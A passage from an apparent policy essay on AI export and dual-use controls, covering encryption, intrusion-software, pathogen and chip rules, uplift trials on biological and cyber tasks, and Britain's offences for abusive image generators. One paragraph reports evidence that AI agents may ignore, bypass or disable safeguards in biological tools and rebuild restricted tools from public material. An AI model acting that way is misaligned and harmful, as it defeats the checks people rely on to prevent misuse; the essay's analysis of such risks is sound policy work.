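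The government mostly stopped loosening the controls once companies had what they wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) observes that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, while privacy groups still worried about government surveillance. Some of the damage from the old controls also outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make certain browsers and websites fall back on the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, which by then anyone could break within hours.

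### Intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar governments added a control on tools for hacking into computers. Journalists and human-rights groups had shown that repressive governments were buying commercial spyware to use on dissidents, and privacy advocates, whose movement had fought the encryption controls, supported this one, according to Just Security. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that the governments acted with little public debate beforehand. They add that the arrangement's lists are likely to grow because each member writes and enforces its own rules, so agreeing to add a technology commits members to little.

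The drafters defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or changes a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in surveillance systems without restricting the malicious code that researchers share for study.

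Security researchers replied that the definition described ordinary engineering. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense at Risk*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program and changes what it does next. Programmers use it to repair security flaws and monitor software. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, altered Windows in a similar way to install itself. The rules exempted malicious code but controlled the tools that produce it. That exemption did not help much, because researchers increasingly use tools that write attacks automatically to show that a flaw is dangerous.

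Bratus and colleagues proposed instead to control software designed to transmit data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user, because spyware has to send stolen data to whoever is spying. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) traced the trouble to the attempt to define a technical capability without reference to what anyone intends to do with it. Any AI rule that refers to "offensive" cyber capability could have the same problem, because a model that can write an attack to prove that a flaw exists has the same skill whether its user means to repair the flaw or exploit it.

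The United States then proposed a very broad version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence to export the controlled items to any country except Canada. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's dual-use export controls, said the items included products for testing a network's defences and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It would normally have refused licences for anything that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

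Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences. The rule could have covered its emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between colleagues. They asked for a standing exemption for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer to get it fixed.

The bureau received almost 300 comments, many making similar points. As it recounted in the Federal Register (2021), it dropped the proposal and returned to the Wassenaar governments in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 they agreed to three changes. The control on tools would now refer to "command and control", which describes how an attacker directs compromised machines. The control on technical knowledge would no longer apply to information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond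 to an attack. Products that only deliver basic software updates would also be exempt.

The US rule of October 2021 adopted these changes and added a broad exception that let exporters send the items to most countries without a licence. The main restrictions applied to exports to governments and some private buyers in countries that concerned the US government, and to exports where the seller knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the tool to break into systems without permission. The bureau received 12 comments this time. Some still raised objections, such as that researchers would have to find out whether a foreign colleague worked for a government, but the bureau kept that requirement.

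The final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), also widened the control slightly by extending the ban on knowingly supplying hackers to exports made under the more generous exception for encryption products. Without this change, an exporter could have avoided the ban by adding encryption to a hacking tool and using that exception.

The result is much narrower than the 2013 text and the 2015 proposal, but it is still an expansion from 2012, when no such control existed and American researchers had one fewer set of rules to check. The outcome also depended on the bureau's decision to ask for comments in 2015. US law did not require it to do so, because export controls involve military and foreign affairs.

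### Experiments on pathogens

Oversight of pathogen research moved in the opposite direction. In 2011 two laboratories reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The US government responded in March 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that others could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The policy covered work that the government carried out or funded. A project needed special review if it both involved one of 15 agents, such as Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, and might produce one of 7 effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

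The list of 15 agents set an unusually clear boundary, because a scientist could tell at once whether a project involved one of them, even if the 7 effects required judgement. But the list left out pathogens that could become dangerous through modification, and the government soon began to add controls that did not depend on it. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Neither coronavirus was on the list. When the government lifted the pause in December 2017, it introduced a separate review, with no fixed list of agents, for work expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

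The Covid-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, drew much more attention to these rules. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended broader oversight in 2023, and in May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged the two systems and gave institutions a year to prepare. The policy replaced the 15 agents with a far longer list of pathogens and toxins, and it required stricter review of experiments that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

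On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement within 120 days and paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order's definition again named seven effects, very close to those of 2012, but instead of the 2012 list of agents it covered any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so scientists remained under a pause whose limits depended largely on how funding agencies read that definition.

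Officials published their reasons for much of this widening, and the advisers debated the 2024 changes in public. The original list had gaps, so nonproliferation advocates can fairly say that the policy caught up with the danger. The final step better supports the other camp, because a policy that had taken years to develop was replaced by executive order before anyone had seen how it worked.

Older export rules on pathogens have extended to AI without being rewritten. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that US law treats giving controlled information to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. When a company tests whether its chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, the questions and answers may be controlled information. The Commerce Department's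 rules exempt many exchanges with citizens of allied countries, but the State Department's rules on militarised agents do not.

A licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. OpenAI complained to the White House about this in October 2025. Bloomfield and colleagues want a narrow exception for safety testing, but they also think the rules give developers a reason to test their models carefully, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public chatbot gave controlled information to a foreign user. A control written for laboratories and weapons programmes may therefore already apply to general-purpose models.

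### Advanced chips and model weights

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, soon offered Chinese customers versions that computed quickly but exchanged data just slowly enough to stay below the second threshold. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of computing performance for a given area of chip, so that buyers could not assemble many small chips instead. It also required licences for about forty more countries, to stop buyers from passing chips on to China.

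In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended chip controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips at all.

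The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Nobody could send the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies could store those weights, in data centres that met strict security standards. In a little over two years, a restriction on selling certain chips to one country had become a worldwide system of controls that also covered some of the AI models trained on them.

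Open-weight models were exempt, however, as were closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, so each new open release could have reduced what the rule covered. The exemption for open weights fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a government wanting to keep a capability scarce will have to restrict them, because this was the most ambitious AI export control so far. The officials who wrote it may have left open models out because of the legal exemption for published software, or because no open model was yet good enough to worry them. Neither reason would necessarily hold for a later government.

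The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Chip companies had opposed the rule, and seven Republican senators had warned that it would burden American firms and drive other countries towards cheap Chinese alternatives. Jenner & Block advised companies not to expect a general loosening. Officials promised a simpler replacement and at the same time issued guidance that exporters might need a licence if they knew a customer would use chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China.

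Since then the government has relied more on individual decisions than on a formula. In 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling one of its weaker chips to China, then allowed the sales within months in return for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to sales of a much stronger chip, and officials began reviewing those sales case by case in January 2026. In June 2026 it sent a letter using its export powers on two models that Anthropic was already running, as described earlier. The restrictions on China have remained after the Diffusion Rule ended, though in a looser form. The idea of controlling models as exports has also returned, but without a general rule defining which models it covers.

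### What moved the lines

| Control | Original line | Later changes | Direction | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Nearly all encryption, with 40-bit commercial products usually allowed | Eased in 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2000 | Narrowed, after an attempt to use it for access to keys | Foreign supply, lost sales, pressure from Congress, lawsuits |
| Intrusion software | Tools that produce or operate intrusion software, and knowledge for developing it (2013) | US proposal abandoned after 2015; exemptions in 2017; US rule in 2021 | Narrowed before the US enforced it; one loophole closed in 2022 | Objections from security companies and researchers |
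| Pathogen experiments | 15 agents and 7 effects (2012) | Extra reviews from 2014; longer list in 2024; pause without a fixed list in 2025 | Widened | Laboratory accidents, Covid-19, gaps in the list |
| Advanced chips | Sales to China of chips above two thresholds (2022) | Widened in 2023 and January 2025; widest version abandoned in May 2025; sales to China partly eased | Widened, then partly dropped | Chips designed to avoid the line; then industry opposition and a new administration |

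Officials responded to evasion in opposite ways. They tightened the 2022 chip thresholds after Nvidia designed chips to fit under them, but eventually gave up on encryption controls after foreign companies sold encryption that American ones could not. The difference seems to be whether they thought they could stop the evasion. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and nearly all of them depend on American technology or customers. By contrast, hundreds of companies could write encryption software, and anyone could copy it.

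If that is right, the enforcement mechanism in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is limited, because a leak encourages a government to widen a control only while widening still looks likely to work. For AI, the effect could differ by target, since a government may give up on controlling published weights and still believe for years that it can control the companies with enough chips to train a frontier model.

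Incidents mattered most for pathogens, where the bird flu papers, the accidents and the pandemic each led to new restrictions. An incident can also prompt a proposal that lawmakers narrow before passing it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

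Both controls that narrowed had imposed heavy costs on organised, well-funded companies. Professional societies represented the scientists affected by the pathogen rules, but those scientists depended on government grants and could not point to billions of dollars in lost exports. Industry opposition does not always succeed, however. Nvidia had strong reason to oppose the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, but the government tightened them anyway. Opponents had more success against the Diffusion Rule, which affected sales to most of the world and was harder to defend as a measure against China.

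A control on biological AI models would mostly burden university laboratories and small companies, which are in a similar position to the pathogen researchers. It might therefore widen within biology with little resistance, but meet much more once it reached the chatbots of large technology companies. That would reassure people who mainly want to protect general-purpose models, but not the biologists. If Stout is right about the large companies' interests, they would not necessarily defend open weights.

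Courts were important only for encryption, and even there they did not end the controls by themselves. Their decisions depended largely on whether source code communicates ideas between people or simply makes a machine work. Nobody reads a model's weights the way programmers read source code, so a developer who claimed a right to publish weights might have a weaker case than Bernstein did.

Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot give a base rate. Controls that provoked a fight are better documented than rules that expanded quietly or stayed the same for thirty years. The count within these four is also uncertain, because the chip controls could be one case of partial collapse, or two cases of widening followed by one of retreat. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped to expand government surveillance, and adding that case or the Feinstein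 bill would change the count.

None of the four closely matches AI, either. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so officials could come to see its spread as a benefit, which is harder to imagine for a model that designs viruses. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can count. The government often funds the laboratories that run pathogen experiments and can stop many of those experiments by withholding money, a power it does not have over private AI companies. The intrusion-software control most resembles a control on AI hacking, since attackers and defenders want the same tools. But the American rule that corrected its flawed 2013 definition took eight years to arrive. A similar mistake in an AI control could shut defenders out for several generations of models before anyone fixed it.

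## The argument that narrow controls miss the main threat

Nonproliferation advocates worry less that a narrow control will spread than that it will stay narrow. If a government restricts virus-design software but leaves chatbots and coding assistants alone, they argue, the people it stops can use a chatbot instead. As a series of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. General-purpose models are gaining the hazardous abilities themselves.
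2. They also help unskilled people choose and operate specialist tools.
3. An attacker who can't get a restricted specialist model can therefore switch to a general-purpose one.
4. A control that spares general-purpose models therefore removes little of the risk.

However, a chatbot can help people use specialist tools without replacing those tools. Someone who has a chatbot run a protein-design program still needs the program, so restricting the program would stop them. Much of the argument depends on how often a general-purpose model can do the job without specialist tools.

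### Who makes the argument, and what they want

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave a broad version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think great powers can deter one another from using AI to seize dominance, but that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. They borrow three methods from the control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and AI companies would detect and block malicious use. All three measures would apply to general-purpose models.

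The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor were answering, worries more about dangers that nobody has foreseen. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised their account of AI as a normal technology and agreed that it fits much of the evidence so far. But he wrote that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses, whereas an AI system that improves itself might rapidly develop frightening new abilities. If he is right, any list of hazardous abilities a legislature draws up in advance will be incomplete. Thompson favours limits on what companies may sell, but Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that he left those limits vague.

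Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the most detailed proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, he argued that the US government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, because it was unclear what form the risks would take and how best to test for them. Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had resolved this uncertainty for cybersecurity, and that the same might soon be true of biological risks.

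Anthropic (2026) published the details on the same day in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to limit the agency's power, such as making it go to court for each remedy or letting it act only on specified violations and not on its own assessment of the risk.

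Amodei is therefore proposing a targeted control that applies to general-purpose models. He expects stricter rules may be needed if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, and Anthropic wants the agency to review which developers are covered at least once a year. Although he sets a clear limit on regulation for now, he doesn't say how far it should eventually go.

Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. It also expected critics to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

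Anthropic's proposal has its own gap, because it would miss most specialist models. When GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current, Halstead wrote in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that no biological tool had yet used 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training. Biological models have grown since, but a university laboratory will not reach the proposal's threshold of earning $500 million a year from AI.

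### What general-purpose models add to an attacker's abilities

The best general-purpose models now match or outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

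Models can do more as agents, when developers connect them to other software and let them work through a task in many steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tests for agents, reports that even general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 do well at biological research tasks with suitable tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, adds that every agent in those tests beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at programming laboratory equipment. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running one model's code assembled DNA correctly.

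Passing a test is easier than carrying out an attack, so researchers have run controlled trials to measure how much AI helps people with harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices hard problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the participants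 were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The gain largely disappeared in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks in summer 2025. The participants had the equipment and safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the work. The main measure was whether they finished three tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

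With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Analysing the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success. People with AI did get further, with a larger share of them than of the group without AI succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often recommended the wrong materials.

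*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 157 people who attempted cyberattacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a full attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

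These trials support the first premise for work at a computer more than for work in a laboratory. They are also out of date. Participants used models from 2025 or earlier, while Amodei bases much of his case on the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Even for current models, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, and it calls for new kinds of trial to measure how much AI helps experts.

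None of the three trials tested the third premise, because they compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. To learn whether attackers could switch, researchers would have to compare people who had a specialist model with people who had only a general-purpose one.

### How agents change access to specialist tools

Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they lacked scientific knowledge and programming skill. He expected that general-purpose models might eventually overcome both barriers by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the results in plain language.

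The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier model developers, thinks this has begun. Its brief of 31 July 2026, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, cites a RAND assessment that agents could already do some of the work of selecting and operating biological tools. The Forum distinguishes two dangers. Agents may let more people use existing capabilities, and they may help skilled people design something worse than they could otherwise make. Agents might do either by combining tools that look fairly safe when evaluators test them one at a time.

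The Forum also describes a way around restrictions on specialist models. An agent might rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers, public data and open-source software, or help someone restore an ability that the developer had filtered out. An attacker would then still need a specialist tool, but would not have to get it from the developer. Safeguards inside the tools may not help much either, since recent experiments cited by the Forum suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

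The brief is preliminary, and much of it concerns what agents "may" do. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little research on how much chat interfaces make biological tools easier to use, and that the effect on overall risk is unclear.

In any case, an agent has few restrictions to get around. Bengio and colleagues report a study that found that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these were fully open source. In another study, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The first two percentages come from a small sample. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the researchers found 1,107 tools and assessed 57 of them in detail, so the percentages correspond to about 13 such tools, 8 of them fully open source.

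Supporters of narrow controls can use these numbers to argue that specialist models are badly neglected and that even modest rules would help. Nonproliferation advocates can use the same numbers to reply that most of the hazardous tools are already public and nobody can recall them. If a novice lacks only the skill to use these tools, and a chatbot supplies it, the chatbot is the part a government can still restrict.

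### How much risk a narrow control removes

A simple formula shows what the disagreement depends on:

Risk removed = *s* × *e* × (1 − *r*)

Here *s* is the share of the risk that comes from specialist models, *e* is how effectively the control keeps those models from attackers, and *r* is the share of blocked attackers who switch to general-purpose models. Nobody has measured these, so the numbers below are illustrative.

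Suppose that 30% of the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack comes from attackers who would use specialist models, and that a control blocks 80% of those attackers. If a general-purpose model is of no use for the attack without the specialist tool, the control removes 24% of the total risk. If half of the blocked attackers switch to a general-purpose model and are just as dangerous with it, the control removes only 12%. If 90% of them switch, it removes 2.4%.

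Economists would call the two kinds of model substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each is more useful with the other. Whether a narrow control is worth having depends partly on which description fits better.

| Assumption | *s* | *e* | *r* | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models can replace specialist ones for half of blocked attackers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
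| They can replace them for nine in ten | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4% |
| They can't replace them | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 24% |
| They can't replace them, but help more people use them | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 48% |
| They can't replace them, but most hazardous specialist models are already public | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 9% |

The fourth row is a possible consequence of the second premise. If agents make specialist tools usable by many more people, a larger share of the risk comes from those tools, and controlling them becomes more valuable. Evidence that chatbots help people use biological tools can therefore support narrow controls. The last row shows why that support may be weak. If 8 of 13 equally dangerous tools are already public, a control that is 80% effective for the other 5 is only about 30% effective overall. That figure would improve over time if new tools replaced the old ones and developers did not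 publish the new ones.

The answer probably varies by task. A chatbot can replace a specialist model for some kinds of DNA design but perhaps not for predicting how a mutation changes a virus. The review reports that Claude designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory experiments, a task that once seemed to require specialist models. This doesn't prove that general models can substitute for specialist ones, since an agent may do such work by running specialist software. An OpenAI paper on international security describes the boundary between specialised and general systems as increasingly blurred, with more general models taking over specialised functions. If that continues, *r* will rise, and a control that removed 24% of the risk when lawmakers passed it might remove 2.4% a few years later. Lawmakers would then have a reason to extend it to general-purpose models or repeal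 it.

Safeguards on general-purpose models lower *r*, because attackers can't switch to a chatbot that refuses to help them. If developers could remove a hazardous ability from a general-purpose model, *r* would fall further. A narrow control may therefore work well only while AI companies police their own chatbots, which the law may not require.

Attackers can also switch the other way, from general-purpose models to specialist biological tools. Bengio and colleagues observe that safeguards on these tools tend to lag behind those on general-purpose models. Even if Amodei's tests made every chatbot safe, a skilled attacker could turn to an unguarded biological tool, so his proposal is open to the same objection as the narrow controls.

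The nonproliferation argument is much stronger in computer security. Mythos is a general-purpose model, and so are the coding assistants that are catching up with it. A rule that covered only specialist hacking models would have an *s* close to zero, so it would remove almost no risk however well officials enforced it.

### Why a narrow control may still be worth having

Supporters of narrow controls can object that the formula, as used so far, treats all attacks as equally harmful. Halstead argues that the main worry about chatbots is that they will teach novices what experts already know, while some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. If so, specialist models determine how much harm an attack can do, and general-purpose models determine how many people can carry one out.

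Suppose there are ten would-be attackers. Nine use chatbots, and the expected harm from each is 1. The tenth uses a specialist model, with an expected harm of 20, which is 69% of the total of 29. A control has an 80% chance of blocking the tenth attacker, who, if blocked, has a 90% chance of switching to a chatbot, with an expected harm of only 1. The control therefore reduces the total expected harm from 29 to about 14, a cut of 53%, even though the attacker would probably switch if blocked.

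The example depends on the figure of 20, and nobody knows the true number. Researchers have used the biological models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in laboratory tests. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no published case in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed that it worked. A pathogen capable of causing a catastrophe would also need several other traits, such as the ability to spread between people. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also complicates the division, because general-purpose agents may raise the upper limit of harm by helping experts combine several specialist tools.

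A control that removes little risk can be worthwhile if it costs little. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic would cost $10 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year. A control that removed 2.4% of that loss would be worth up to $240 million a year, and one that removed 12% would be worth up to $1.2 billion. Checks on the users of a few dozen hazardous models might cost much less than that, while a rule that slowed vaccine research throughout biology could cost much more.

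Narrow controls have drawbacks besides the money they cost. Nonproliferation advocates could say that a weak control gives lawmakers an excuse to do nothing else. Openness advocates would object that it makes broader controls easier to adopt, as in the earlier voting example. Both objections matter more when the control removes 2.4% of the risk than when it removes 24%.

Physical work is also an obstacle for biological attackers, who, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, have to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply practical skills that are hard to learn from text. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory.

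These barriers lower the total risk, which weakens the case for every kind of AI control. They strengthen the case for narrow controls in particular only if they stop novices more often than experts. More of the remaining risk would then come from skilled people who can use specialist models, so *s* would be higher. The barriers may weaken as robots take over laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to need less human skill as more laboratories let customers run experiments remotely.

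### Switching away from controlled general-purpose models

Even if narrow controls miss most of the threat, broader ones might too. Suppose that the other 70% of the risk runs through general-purpose models and that a control on the largest companies blocks 80% of the attackers who would use those models. If 90% of those blocked switch to open-weight models, the control removes only 5.6% of the total risk. That is more than the 2.4% the narrow control removes under the same assumptions, but the broader control restricts products that many people use for harmless purposes.

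The result would be better if open-weight models were much less capable or if the control applied to them too, though extending it would raise the earlier worry about licensing. Amodei discussed open weights in a separate post in July 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model need controls at all. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Both attackers and defenders could use these programs, but defenders had better access to their own systems and came to rely on the programs. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that adjusting to such tools was painful at times, and that poorly defended organisations, such as schools and hospitals, will be at real risk from AI. Their argument is weaker for biology, because defenders can't repair human bodies as quickly as software.

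Nonproliferation advocates could accept much of this and still want controls to allow time to build defences. Anthropic covers resilience in the second part of its framework, including disease surveillance and stockpiles, and wants attacks to be harder to carry out and easier to recover from "wherever the capability originates". It warns that the most important of these defences take years to build, which is much longer than the delay Narayanan and Kapoor expect from restrictions on AI.

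## Boundaries set by a model's purpose, training data or computing power

A government that wants to restrict hazardous AI can base its rules on a model's purpose, its training data, the computing power used to train it, or how many kinds of task it handles, without measuring what each model can do. A developer knows most of these facts before training begins. Britain, the United States and the European Union have all written rules of this kind, and biosecurity researchers have proposed another.

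### Purpose: Britain's law on abusive image generators

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains the clearest rules based on purpose. It creates separate offences for image generators that produce child sexual abuse material and for "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake intimate images.

The offence on child abuse images covers AI models made to produce them, which had been legal even though the images were already banned. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take off-the-shelf models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a specific child, and sometimes sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found one web page with links to models featuring 128 named victims.

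Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a "thing" for creating these images faces up to five years in prison. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service. The official text marks section 72 and the matching sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland as prospective, so ministers have apparently not yet brought the offence into force.

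This boundary is about as principled as one could be. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for a model optimised to produce abuse images. The exceptions are investigators, intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people who test safeguards, and the Act provides for all of them. The ban therefore takes almost nothing from honest users, unlike a ban on general image models. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse.

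The offence covers only part of the threat. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream image model. Lord Russell, a member of the House of Lords, told ministers that generators designed mainly for abuse were "the tip of the iceberg" and that all the other generators were doing the damage.

### How the Grok scandal moved the line

Pressure to ban nudification tools began before the Grok scandal. A parliamentary committee concluded in March 2025 that such apps had no legitimate use, as the online-safety charity SWGfL recounts, and the government later promised to ban them. Then, in early January 2026, people used Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create and share sexualised fake images of real people on the social network X. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the Commons that the images were illegal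 and that some showed children as young as 11, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media* (2026).

The government at first excluded general-purpose systems from the planned ban. On 14 January a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the Lords that the offence would not cover general-purpose tools "not designed solely or principally" to generate non-consensual images (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). The government also said that day that it preferred to regulate nearly all AI "at the point of use", meaning through rules about what people do with it. Critics thought the government had failed to learn from Grok. A text dated 3 February in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) criticises the promised ban for applying only to products "with that specific purpose".

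By 2 March the position had changed. When another minister, Baroness Levitt, introduced the new offence in the Lords, she said it would cover tools made or supplied for generating intimate images, "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose" (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The offence is now section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years.

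A prosecution under section 99 has three steps:

1. The prosecutor proves that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered to supply the tool.
2. The prosecutor proves that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant did so for use as a generator of fake intimate images.
3. The defendant can still escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent.

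The prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. In *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a human rights memorandum, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice describe this as strict liability.

It is hard to say whether the offence would cover a system like Grok. Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned for broader rules, objected that a company would escape if its software produced these images merely because nobody had trained it properly. Levitt replied that the criminal law rarely punishes accidents and that regulation might work better. The wording leaves courts some room between these positions. If a company releases a photo editor, learns that thousands of customers are using it to undress strangers, and keeps selling it without adding a filter, the program has not changed, but a reasonable person might now take a different view of the company's purpose in supplying it. A developer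 may therefore be unable to tell beforehand whether the offence would cover its product.

A hard case on the other side is an app that lets consenting adults make intimate images of themselves. Its developer could face prosecution because the app generates intimate images. Consent matters only to the defence, and the developer would have to prove that the app's checks were good enough.

The government also gave itself a way to regulate general-purpose systems outside the criminal law. The House of Commons Library (2026) lists, among the government's own amendments, a power to change the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce harm from AI tools. That law requires online services to deal with illegal content. According to the law firm Wiggin, in *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026), ministers can use the power against illegal AI-generated content and against the use of AI services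 for "priority offences", which include fraud and drug offences as well as sexual ones. Ministers proposed the power after a scandal over fake sexual images, but it could also lead to rules on chatbots that help with fraud.

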